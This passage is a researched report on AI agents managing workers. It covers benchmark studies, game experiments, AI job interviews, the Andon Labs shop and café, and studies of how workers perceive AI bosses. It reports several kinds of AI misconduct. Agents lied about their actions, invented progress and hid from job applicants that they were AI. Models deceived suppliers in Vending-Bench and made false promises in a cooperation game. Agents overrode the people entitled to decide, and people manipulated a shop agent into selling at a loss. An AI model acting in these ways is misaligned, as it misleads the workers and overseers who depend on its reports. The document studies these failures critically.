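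The evidence on favouritism is the least clear. American managers in the OECD survey mostly thought that algorithmic tools made decisions less biased, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to think that the tools made no difference or made bias worse. But the managers were judging their own decisions, which people do badly. Automated dispatch stops human dispatchers from saving the best trips for their friends, which helps drivers they dislike. Yet Uber's dynamic pricing still left a few drivers better off and many worse off. Drivers might have noticed a human dispatcher favouring others, but those who lost out under dynamic pricing had no way to find out why.

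A fair test of these benefits would compare how software and human managers, including bad ones, treat the same workers. The surveys and the Uber study compare software with whatever came before it or with other workplaces, so they may leave out the worst human managers, and replacing those managers is the strongest argument for automation.

### What should carry over to AI managers

Nearly all this evidence concerns software that follows rules or makes narrow predictions. The surveys would also overlook some newer ways for managers to hand over part of a decision, such as asking a chatbot whom to promote or dismiss, because the OECD asked about 15 specific tools and the Commission asked about systems that act with little or no human input. Such use could already be widespread. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU*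 (2025) reports that 30% of EU workers had used AI for work, and that about a quarter of those had used it for planning and scheduling.

The findings about incentives are the most likely to carry over to AI managers. Uber's drivers waited longer without pay because waiting cost Uber almost nothing, and Amazon kept its speed targets because slower work threatened deliveries. An AI manager with the same goals would face the same trade-offs, even if its messages were polite. It might even pursue those goals more effectively than a points counter, which can only enforce a target, because an AI agent could look for new ways to meet it, such as splitting more shifts or finding out which workers never complain.

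The effects of close monitoring should carry over to AI management too, because an AI manager needs detailed data about people's work to manage them. It can also interpret messages and conversations, which older software mostly couldn't. Few European firms monitor what workers say, but an AI manager that talks with workers will collect this information routinely. If it also sets pay, it could use a chat about rent or childcare to infer how little someone would accept.

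The problem of unexplained decisions may not carry over to AI managers in the same form. The Uber driver who wondered why no trips were coming had nobody to ask. An AI manager can answer such questions, and a worker can tell it that she was on approved leave before it dismisses her. But a fluent explanation is useful only if it gives the real reason. If Uber kept its formula secret, a chatbot could reassure drivers about their pay without telling them anything they could check.

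Language models could make management less consistent, and consistency is the best-supported benefit of the older systems. A model's answer can depend on how a worker words her excuse, so two people who were equally late might be treated differently because one writes better.

The results from warehouses and taxis may also be a poor guide to offices. In the Commission's survey, workers whose location was tracked and whose tasks were directed by software had worse conditions. Conditions were generally no worse for workers whose computer activity was monitored and whose performance was scored, most of whom had office-based jobs. AI managers like the one Masters and colleagues designed would mainly run office work. Office workers may have been better off because their tasks were hard to specify and time, so they kept some discretion over how to work. A language model could remove much of that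 discretion, because it can break a vague project into small tasks and check each one.

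## How well do AI agents perform managerial tasks in tests?

Masters and colleagues, who designed the Manager Agent for office work, built a simulator called MA-Gym to test how well existing models could do the agent's job. They wrote 20 projects for the simulator, from a marketing campaign to a bank's application for a licence.

### Management as a graph of tasks

The simulator models management as a turn-based game. On each turn the agent takes one action, such as assigning a task, splitting it or sending a message. The workers then carry out every assigned task whose prerequisites are complete. The agent can see the graph of tasks, the workers' skills and the messages so far. It may not see what is in a finished document or how much the client cares about speed, quality and cost, so it has to look or ask. Workers join and leave partway through, and in some projects the client's priorities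 change.

One of the paper's examples is the goal "Write an updated quarterly report for the client". Here is a simple task graph for it, with mostly invented tasks and times:

| Task | Must wait for | Worker | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Collect the quarter's figures | Nothing | AI agent | 1 |
| B. Draw the charts | A | AI agent | 1 |
| C. Write the commentary | A | Human analyst | 3 |
| D. Tailor the report to the client | B and C | AI agent | 1 |
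| E. Approve the report | D | Human director | 2 |

The tasks add up to eight hours of work, but B and C can happen at the same time, so the report could be ready in seven hours (1 + 3 + 1 + 2). The charts could be two hours late without delaying the report, but any delay in the commentary would hold it up. A good manager would therefore check on the analyst first.

In the paper's example, the tailored report fails a check and the agent stops the work. It must then decide how to finish the job, perhaps by inspecting the output, rewriting the instructions and reassigning the task. A manager that missed the problem would waste two hours of the director's time.

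Masters and colleagues compared three managers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. One reasoned about what to do on every turn. Another assigned every task at the start and then left the workers alone. The third took random actions. The workers, including the "human" ones, were simulated. Each manager ran every project five times, and a language model scored the results against a list of 10 to 25 deliverables.

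| Average score (0 to 1) | Deliverables completed | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned on every turn | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Assigned everything at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Took random actions | 0.14 | 0.43 |

The AI agent that managed only at the start got more done than the one that managed step by step. It was also faster on 16 of the 20 projects, finishing the marketing campaign 83 simulated hours sooner. The step-by-step manager often left tasks waiting for work that a simulated human had not finished. However, it was better at following rules, such as getting a required sign-off, especially on projects with many documents to audit.

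Judging by the action logs, GPT-5 took a narrow approach to management. Across all the runs, about 75% of its actions assigned tasks and only 6% were messages. In one run, where it had to produce a report on whether a bank held enough capital, 24 of its first 30 actions assigned tasks and four checked who was free. None inspected any work or sent a message. The older GPT-4.1 sent more than twice as many messages as GPT-5 but completed fewer deliverables.

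### A day among colleagues

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models are much better at office work. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 68% of its simulated workdays in CoworkerBench, whereas Barres and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed 20%.

The benchmark has 100 workdays across 60 occupations, with 482 simulated colleagues who have their own goals and authority. Most of the jobs are not managerial, but the agent has to get approvals, warn people about problems and keep confidences, all of which managers also need to do.

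Each workday has a list of things the agent must or must not do, with 566 across all the days. The agent fails the day if it breaks any of these requirements. A language model grades the records and quotes evidence for each verdict. Two human reviewers read 150 of the days, discussed them and agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts. In the other eight cases, the model passed a day that the reviewers failed, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

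On 27 of the tasks, professionals did the same job and faced the same checks.

| Share of checks passed | Professionals | Average agent | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work, such as getting figures right | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Working with others, apart from discretion | 53% | 74% | 95% |
| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% | 80% |

The test conditions favoured the agents. The professionals were new to the company, and their clock ran eight times faster than real time, while an agent's turn took 30 simulated seconds no matter how much it read. The professionals were rushed even on the roughly two-thirds of days when they had an AI assistant. The table therefore can't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is more discreet than an experienced manager who knows her staff. But the professionals had the same disadvantages on every kind of check, and the average agent's large lead still disappeared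 on the checks that required discretion.

Some of the failures would be serious in a manager. Over nearly 6,000 workdays, agents publicly exposed a colleague's mistake 244 times and singled someone out in front of the team 127 times, although only some of the tasks tested for this. They also overrode the person entitled to decide 309 times and gave in to pressure from people with no authority 271 times. An AI manager that did the same might post Dana's late arrivals in the staff chat, or change the rota because an insistent employee demanded it.

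Other AI models often failed to notice such mistakes. Barres and colleagues showed five models the record of a workday, without the list of checks, and asked whether the agent had handled it well. Four of the five approved more than half of the days that the agent had failed. When GPT-6.2 Astra had offered an advertiser a slot without approval, they approved the day every time and often praised the offer.

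### AI managers with AI workers

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave language models the power to punish or reward in a public goods game, a standard economics experiment on cooperation. Neither of the two tests above gives the agent this power.

Five players each get 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally. A player who contributes c tokens therefore ends the round with:

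20 − c + (1.6 × total contributions) / 5

If every player contributes all 20 tokens, each gets 32. But each token a player contributes returns only 0.32 tokens to that player, so someone who keeps all 20 while the others contribute all of theirs gets 45.6. If everyone keeps their tokens, each ends up with 20.

A manager can see how much each worker contributed and can spend up to ten tokens a round on punishment. Each token spent takes three from a worker. A worker gains 13.6 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them, so the manager can make this unprofitable by spending five tokens to take away 15. The manager has a similar budget for rewards.

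When the models played with copies of themselves, without a manager or any way to communicate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always contributed something, Grok 3 did so 16% of the time and Qwen Plus never did. When they could exchange messages and had a manager, which was another copy of the model, Grok always contributed and Qwen did so 56% to 76% of the time. Qwen also repeatedly sent messages promising contributions that it didn't make.

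To separate the manager's influence from the workers', Seyedin and colleagues put one model in charge of four copies of another.

| Manager | Workers | How often players contributed | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Grok | 100% | 20.0 |
| Grok | Claude | 100% | 19.9 |
| Grok | Qwen | 95% | 19.0 |
| Claude | Qwen | 93% | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen | 91% | 13.4 |
| Qwen | Claude | 100% | 10.0 |

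The researchers concluded that the model used for the workers determined whether a group cooperated, and that the manager affected only how much the workers contributed. Claude and Grok workers contributed in every round under every manager, while no manager got Qwen workers to do so.

This conclusion depends on counting any contribution, even a single token, as cooperation. The amounts contributed suggest that the manager mattered a great deal. Qwen workers gave 19.0 tokens under Grok but 13.4 under GPT-4o. In another experiment, four copies of Claude and one of Qwen contributed an average of 19.5 tokens without a manager but 10.0 with Qwen in charge. The paper's statement that "a weak manager cannot break good workers" is therefore hard to accept. None of the managers in the table punished or rewarded anyone, so their influence must have come from something else, such as their messages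 or the example they set. But each pairing played only two games, and the paper does not report how much results varied, so all of these differences are uncertain.

Models that were good workers weren't necessarily good managers. GPT-4o contributed almost every time when it had no manager, but the groups it managed earned less than those managed by four of the other five models. Groups managed by Grok earned the second most. In this ranking, each model managed copies of itself, so the results partly reflect how well the models performed as workers.

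The game provides little evidence about how human staff would behave. Its workers can't resign, get tired or carry a reputation into their next job, and they are instructed to maximise their earnings. A person who thinks a punishment is unfair might look for other work, complain to colleagues or do the minimum from then on. Seyedin and colleagues told some models that the other players were human, which changed almost nothing, and suggest that their findings may carry over to teams of people and AI. That argument is weak because the test shows how models treat supposed humans, not how humans would treat an AI manager.

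### Job interviews with real applicants

The best evidence involving real people covers one part of hiring. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment drew on 70,884 applications. The company randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent, "Anna AI", told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. After the interview, applicants took a language and reasoning test, and human recruiters made all the decisions about job offers.

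Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a recruiter. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse than they did.

Offers rose by 12%, and among applicants who accepted one, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to start the job. Together, these increases roughly account for the rise in job starts (1.12 × 1.06 ≈ 1.19). In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive.

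Jabarian and Henkel's explanation is that the AI collected more useful information because it was more consistent. It covered more topics on average, although the share of its interviews that counted as comprehensive was only slightly higher (42%, compared with 39% for human interviewers). But recruiters had conducted the human-led interviews they judged, whereas they judged the AI's interviews from the record, so some of the difference might come from having someone else do the interview, human or AI. A fourth group, in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided, could have tested this.

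When applicants could choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% picked the AI. They had lower test scores on average than those who picked a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that, in a later study with the same company, offering the choice helped employers and highly skilled applicants but put less experienced ones at a disadvantage. Among applicants assigned to the AI, 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and technical problems affected another 7%.

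The AI had no formal authority over hiring, and recruiters don't seem to have simply deferred to it. They gave its interviews higher scores than their own, but relied less on those scores and more on the language test when making hiring decisions. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one of their own, which would use up some of the time saved by having the AI conduct interviews.

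The sample is large, but *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that it comes from one company, one country and one type of job. Results might differ in interviews for a senior post with few applicants and no standard list of questions. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the experiment, though the company had no role in the analysis.

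### Which parts of management remain untested

| Study | What the AI did | Whom it dealt with | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters and colleagues | Planned projects and assigned work | Simulated people and AI agents | Deliverables, rules followed, time |
| Barres and colleagues | Did a job among colleagues | Simulated people | Conduct during one workday |
| Seyedin and colleagues | Could punish and reward workers | AI models | Contributions to a shared pool |
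| Jabarian and Henkel | Interviewed applicants | Real people | Job offers, starts and one-month retention |

The studies that gave agents broader managerial jobs were less likely to involve real people. The agents that planned whole projects had simulated staff, and the one that met real applicants only asked them questions. None of the four studies had an AI set a real person's goals, judge their work over several months, decide their pay or discipline them. Evidence on dismissal comes from other sources, including a test of seven models and a few real businesses that agents have run.

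Performance appraisal may be the most important gap, because decisions on pay, discipline and dismissal depend on it. To appraise Dana fairly, an AI manager would need to distinguish a careless employee from a good one whose bus is unreliable. Simulations can't test this well, because researchers write the simulated workers' reasons for being late. A better test would have AI and human managers appraise the same employees without seeing each other's appraisals, and then check which appraisals better predicted the employees' later work. It would have to run for much longer than a month.

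## What happened when AI agents ran businesses with human staff?

A few companies have put AI agents in charge of small businesses that employ people. The best-documented of these businesses is Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco whose manager is an agent called Luna. In July 2026, the shop's owner, a start-up called Andon Labs, dismissed an employee on Luna's recommendation. Andon Labs also owns a café in Stockholm that another agent runs.

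### From vending machines to a shop

Project Vend, the forerunner of both businesses, had customers but no staff. Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claudius, an agent that ran on Anthropic's model Claude, run a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Anthropic found that Claudius was good at tracking down suppliers. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products.

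Claudius was much worse at refusing bad deals. After one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, others wanted one too, and they talked Claudius into selling the cubes at a loss. It also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. In a second phase, Anthropic gave it a better model and proper tools to track stock, customers and payments. Loss-making weeks mostly stopped, but the agent remained naive about contracts and impostors. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal manipulated a similar agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

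By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines at AI companies and similar firms. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), its agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs to restock the machines. The company then decided that vending machines had become "too easy" for the best models. Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store* quotes the company's explanation that it signed a three-year lease on a shop to make the job harder.

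### How Luna opened the shop and hired staff

Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It runs the shop by email and phone and can see inside through security cameras. Customers tell Luna by telephone what they are buying, and Luna adds up the total on an iPad, Moneywise reports.

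Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. Its stated reason was that mentioning this in an advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". The worry has some basis, but only a small minority of applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment refused to talk to a machine. Luna's applicants also had more reason to want to know, because they would be working for the AI, not just talking to it for 15 minutes.

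Luna also paid the women it hired $2 an hour less than the man, according to the business magazine SUCCESS. That comes to about $4,000 a year in a full-time job. The shop had too few employees to show whether the model favours men. The gap may have come from how Luna negotiated, because a manager that raises its offers when people ask for more will underpay those who don't. Luna did this, according to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a newsletter that an AI agent appears to write.

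### How Luna managed the shop

The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in. Another time, it arranged for a technician and an Andon Labs staff member to be at the shop early one Sunday, although the staff member wasn't working that day.

Luna also tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently because it had trouble with a menu of locations. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus 999 on sale.

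SUCCESS reports that Luna used the security cameras to check on staff, and that one check led it to introduce a rule about phones. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists this surveillance as a privacy concern. It also records that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop. A manager that watches staff through a camera and gives them orders by email relies on its own records to know what has happened, so false statements about even its minor actions are a serious fault.

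When Luna failed, its staff could do little. In June, two visitors from the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. Staff in most shops know how to use the till and are allowed to when the manager is away, but the employee on duty couldn't accept any form of payment because nobody had given staff permission. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Luna sent payment links that didn't work, and the mugs arrived broken.

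### The dismissal, step by step

Andon Labs announced the dismissal on 14 August 2026, and TIME reported it the same day in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). The fullest sequence of events comes from combining The Next Web's account with TechFeed's Japanese summary of an article by The Decoder and *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the TIME report.

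1. Six days before hiring the employee, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal.
2. Luna lost track of the handbook. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals.
3. Someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to find the handbook in its memory and consider whether the employee was still a good fit.
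4. Luna noticed the pattern and recommended a formal warning.
5. The person at Andon Labs told Luna that people had already spoken formally to the employee several times, without success.
6. Luna recommended dismissal. It thought that the news should come in a conversation, which meant that a human would have to deliver it.
7. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee.

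The employee was late for about three in four shifts, so the third late arrival would typically have come around the fourth shift. A manager that remembered its own handbook could have sent a warning within weeks, while the employee still had time to improve.

Reports disagree about what Luna did in the meantime. According to The Next Web and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, it gave escalating warnings and arranged extra training for months. Goryachev, a consultant, writes that it let every late arrival pass without a warning. Goryachev's version fits the other evidence better, because Luna's first recommendation was a formal warning, which would be odd if it had already given several, and a human had to tell it about the earlier conversations.

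They also disagree about which version of Claude Luna was running on. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed names the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Both could be right about different months, since SFist (2026) named Sonnet 4.6 in April, when the shop was new, and Andon Labs could have switched models before July. If Luna was running on Opus 4.8 by then, a weak model can't fully explain the forgotten handbook.

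The decision itself was not especially harsh. According to TechFeed, the employee had also bought personal snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission. A colleague who still works there told Pirate Wires (2026) that the employee had been unreliable. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

The process was less fair than the result. Luna had been telling staff not to worry about being late, and someone who hears that for weeks may reasonably conclude that the written rule no longer applies. If Dana worked for Luna, she could be late all spring without consequences and then lose her job because someone reminded Luna of the rule.

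### How much of the decision was Luna's?

Andon Labs called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. But its staff raised the matter, pointed Luna to the rule and supplied the information that changed Luna's recommendation from a warning to dismissal. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* similarly describes Luna as agreeing to the dismissal after further prompting. LobsterBlog says the human manager had made clear that dismissal was the desired outcome, but the other accounts support only the claim that a person gave Luna a reason to be stricter.

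In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the humans kept formal authority and may also have held most of the real authority, though the announcement credited Luna. An employer who wanted to dismiss someone without seeming responsible could likewise ask an agent leading questions until it recommended the dismissal.

Andon Labs acknowledged that Luna had "needed a nudge", and in the blog post quoted by The Star it described the dismissal as "a single event". A better test of Luna's judgement would give it the same attendance record several times and vary only what the human says next. If a remark that the employee was popular with customers led to a second chance as often as the original remark led to a dismissal, Luna would mostly be following the human's latest remark.

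### The café in Stockholm

In Stockholm, Andon Labs signed a lease on a café and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority over its operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the first two weeks, when curiosity can bring in customers regardless of who runs the business. Fortune (2026) reported that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers without human help.

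Mona lacked practical knowledge of the kitchen. It ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also tried to deal with fresh tomatoes going off by ordering 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas began displaying its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf in view of customers, according to an Andon Labs post that Willison (2026) quotes.

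These mistakes did little harm because the baristas understood the kitchen and felt free to contradict their manager, even in front of customers. Staff who worried about their next contract might have put the eggs in the oven instead of objecting.

### Managers who said yes to everything

Both agents were far more lenient than most employers. According to LobsterBlog, they approved every request for time off, including seven that came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the business closed. They forgave all 27 late arrivals and paid above the market rate. Luna once offered to send an employee money through the payment app Venmo, although it had no account.

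Agreeing to employees' requests didn't always protect them. One employee asked to work every day in May to save for a car, and Luna agreed, which LobsterBlog describes as a breach of California labour law. Luna later wrote, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." The comment fits what happened, but a language model can write a convincing explanation of its behaviour without reliable access to the cause.

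This leniency resembles the flattery that makes language models poor coaches. Agreeing with whoever is writing is easy when the people it harms aren't part of the conversation, such as customers who will find the door locked if an employee gets tomorrow off. The same tendency could also explain why Luna became stricter when someone from Andon Labs wrote to it.

Other models might have been tougher. Andon Labs reran the dismissal case on seven models, and its tests also found that models differed widely in how often they sided with employees. When the interests of staff and the business conflicted, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 sided with employees 63% of the time, according to LobsterBlog, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. If the scenarios allowed only two answers, GPT-5.6 Sol sided with employees 26% of the time, less than half as often as GLM 5.2. An employer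 could therefore change how it treats its staff by switching models, even if its written policies stayed the same.

Such scenarios are a limited guide to what an agent will do over several months, because they put all the relevant facts in front of the model. Luna had the rule and at least some of the attendance record, but it didn't connect the two until someone told it to look.

### What the shop's finances show

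Luna predicted that the shop would make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely (KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). The bank balance instead fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, 凤凰网 reports. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* says that the shop was "down $62k", but that seems to be the money left rather than the loss, which was about $39,000.

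Even the correct figure is hard to interpret. The Hustle puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $37,500 for five months. Andon Market's website lists 56 opening hours a week. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, one worker for all those hours would cost about $4,900 a month, or roughly $22,000 from the opening in April to the middle of August. Rent and wages alone would come to about $59,000, before Luna bought any stock. Either sales covered a fair part of the costs or Andon Labs paid some of them from another account, and the balance alone isn't enough to tell which.

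The stock was poor. Luna bought misprinted mugs and $700 worth of prints of its own art, and often reordered products that didn't sell. RetailOwner quotes a New York Times reporter who found empty front windows, no sign outside, four copies of a book about mushrooms and "so many candles". The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) suggests that SFGATE, a local news site that visited in September, was also unimpressed: "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

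Petersson thought that lenient management and bad business judgement might both have contributed to the losses. Bad judgement seems more important, because strict timekeeping might have kept the shop open for more hours but would not have made people want the stock.

The financial loss is also the reason the OECD's database gives for classifying the case as an AI incident. *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (OECD, 2026), another AI-generated entry, cites "significant financial harm to the store". It is strange to name the store as the victim, since the owners had expected to lose money and an employee had lost a job.

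### HurumoAI and hiring by the task

Nearly all the staff at HurumoAI were AI agents. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded the company to develop Sloth Surf, an app that would procrastinate online on its users' behalf. His agents included a chief technology officer called Ash and a marketing lead called Megan, and they could communicate by email, Slack, text and phone.

The agents often invented progress. Ratliff, quoted by Newser, says Ash would mention user testing that had never happened, save it to memory and then treat it as fact. The agents also did nothing until something triggered them, a problem Luna also had.

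HurumoAI also had an agent supervise a human intern. An invented memory does more damage there than in a chat between agents, because the supervisor might blame the intern for not following up on tests that nobody had run. The intern would then have to prove to the agent that its own record was wrong.

Agents can also hire people for a single task. Luna found painters through the review site Yelp, and the vending-machine agents paid Andon Labs to fill the machines. Online marketplaces where agents hire people let any agent that can pay do the same. The agent then acts more like a customer than an employer. It assigns the work and judges the result, but doesn't have to plan anyone's hours or keep track of them for months, which Luna did worst, so agents may be better at this than at running a shop. But the worker lacks the protection Luna's staff had from a human employer that guaranteed their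 pay.

### Why Andon Labs does this, and what critics say

Andon Labs says it wants to find out how autonomous businesses go wrong before they become common. Petersson expects AI to run some companies completely and to employ people. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, argues that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage" and says that the company is building a "Safe Autonomous Organization".

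Yet Andon Labs relies on humans in the loop to protect its own staff. It is their legal employer, guarantees their pay and says it would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. When the shop opened, the company wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added, "For now." These precautions are sensible in an experiment on people's jobs, but they mean the shop can't show what would happen at a firm without them.

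The most common objection is that the whole project is advertising. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the shop had no clear purpose except as a marketing tool for Andon Labs, and admitted that reporting on it served the company's interests. On its website, the shop promotes its appearance on the front page of The New York Times. Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that it was opening up its platform, so it may now also benefit commercially from the attention.

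Luna wrote a post, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, to answer the charge that it was a stunt. Someone had asked for logs that separated human decisions from AI ones. Luna replied that it made dozens of decisions a day, and that no human had approved its recent orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards or its changes to the staff schedule. When the checkout tool broke, Luna asked the people it calls "the Board" for help. Its claim to act without approval is plausible for routine matters, but Luna has lied about its actions, so its own account is weak evidence. According to The Next Web, every important decision has followed a human prompt.

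Andon Labs' reports may be accurate even though the company wants publicity. Much of what it has disclosed is embarrassing, including the forgotten handbook and the nudge, and a company that only wanted to sell AI managers would probably have left both out. A larger problem is that unusual events are more likely to be reported. Exploding eggs and a first dismissal make better stories than an ordinary week in which the rota worked, so the published record probably overstates how eventful these businesses are. Press coverage also makes the workplaces less typical, because it attracts visitors who want to see the AI and staff know that reporters may call.

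Another criticism, about the kind of work left for people, comes from an essay by banapana (2026), which applies the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" to the shop's staff. A centaur is a person whose abilities are extended by a machine, while in a reverse centaur the machine is in charge and the person does physical work for it. The description fits the employee who could not sell a mug, but it fits the baristas less well because they overruled Mona about the eggs.

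Petersson worries that the leniency won't last. LobsterBlog quotes him telling TIME that developers were increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and to follow goals", and that people might not want to live with the result if such models could also fire them.

Andon Labs' later tests give some support to this. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), each model started with $500 and a simulated vending machine and had a simulated year to make as much money as it could. All three models deceived their suppliers.

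| Model | Average final balance over six runs | How it deceived suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Made up price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |

Claude Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers but earned less than the older Claude Opus 5, which averaged $11,182, so deception and profit did not simply rise together. The simulated business has no employees, so the test can't show how these models would treat staff. But a model that misleads a supplier about agreed terms might also mislead workers like Luna's, who agreed on pay and hours with an agent.

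## How do people respond to being managed by AI?

Luna's staff had a manager that was both an AI and unusually lenient, so we can't tell from their reactions which of the two they were responding to. Experiments can separate these effects by giving people the same decision and changing only whether they think a person or an AI made it.

### The same decision from a person and a machine

*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) reports an early experiment of this kind. In September 2016, 228 Americans each read about one of four decisions at work, described as made by either a manager or an algorithm. They rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how much they trusted the manager or algorithm to make good decisions.

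| Decision | Fairness, human | Fairness, algorithm | Trust, human | Trust, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning a maintenance check in a factory | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Calling in a barista at a few hours' notice | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating a call-centre worker | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

Participants in Lee's study found algorithms less fair than managers at hiring and evaluation. Lee had expected the opposite, because an algorithm has no favourites. Most participants thought an algorithm would judge applicants by keywords or misread a worker's tone of voice, but assumed a manager had the skill and authority to do the job.

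Lee slightly overstated the results for the factory and café decisions in concluding that people considered humans and algorithms equally fair. Readers rated the human about a third of a point higher both times, but each version had only about 28 readers, too few to distinguish a gap that small from chance.

The content of the decision also mattered a lot. Participants disliked the decision to call in the barista at short notice, whoever made it. One objected that the algorithm wouldn't consider "how far Riley might have to travel", which is much like Dana's problem with her bus.

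Language models can now interpret a conversation, which weakens the objection that computers can't. But people may also want a manager to care about them. *AI managers may be efficient do workers trust them* (Li and Bitterly, 2025) describes an experiment in which 400 American employees imagined working as delivery drivers. Half had an AI manager and half a human one, with the same pay and monitoring. Those with the AI manager trusted it much less than the others trusted the human, which Li and Bitterly attribute to a perception that the AI lacked concern for workers' interests.

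In further studies with more than 1,500 American employees, the gap between human and AI managers depended on the situation. People strongly preferred a human when they were in distress or felt they were losing control, even if the AI did exactly what the human would have done. For routine requests, an AI could earn similar trust by being reliable. Dana might be happy for an AI to approve a shift swap, but a kind email about her mother's illness would probably mean less to her if she knew an AI had sent it.

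Li and Bitterly also surveyed 400 food delivery riders in China. For half of them, an algorithm handled all management, including penalties and dismissals. The other half used the same app but also had human managers, who held daily check-ins, corrected unfair assignments and helped riders challenge penalties. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that the boss is a machine, because the human managers also changed what happened to the riders. Riders trusted the combined system more when they saw managers hold morning meetings or publicly correct the app's mistakes, which suggests that human help has to be visible to build trust.

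Cui and Yasseri (2025), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, offered a small bonus because imagined jobs have no consequences. They had 556 Americans work in teams of three to identify a robber in a cartoon. Each team was told that a manager, either human or AI, would give the best player an extra 50p. There was actually no manager, and software picked the winner at random, so the supposed AI and human managers were equally good judges.

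Winners rated their managers as more trustworthy, competent and fair than they had expected, and losers generally rated them lower. Losers who thought they had contributed more than their teammates were especially critical, whether the manager was human or AI.

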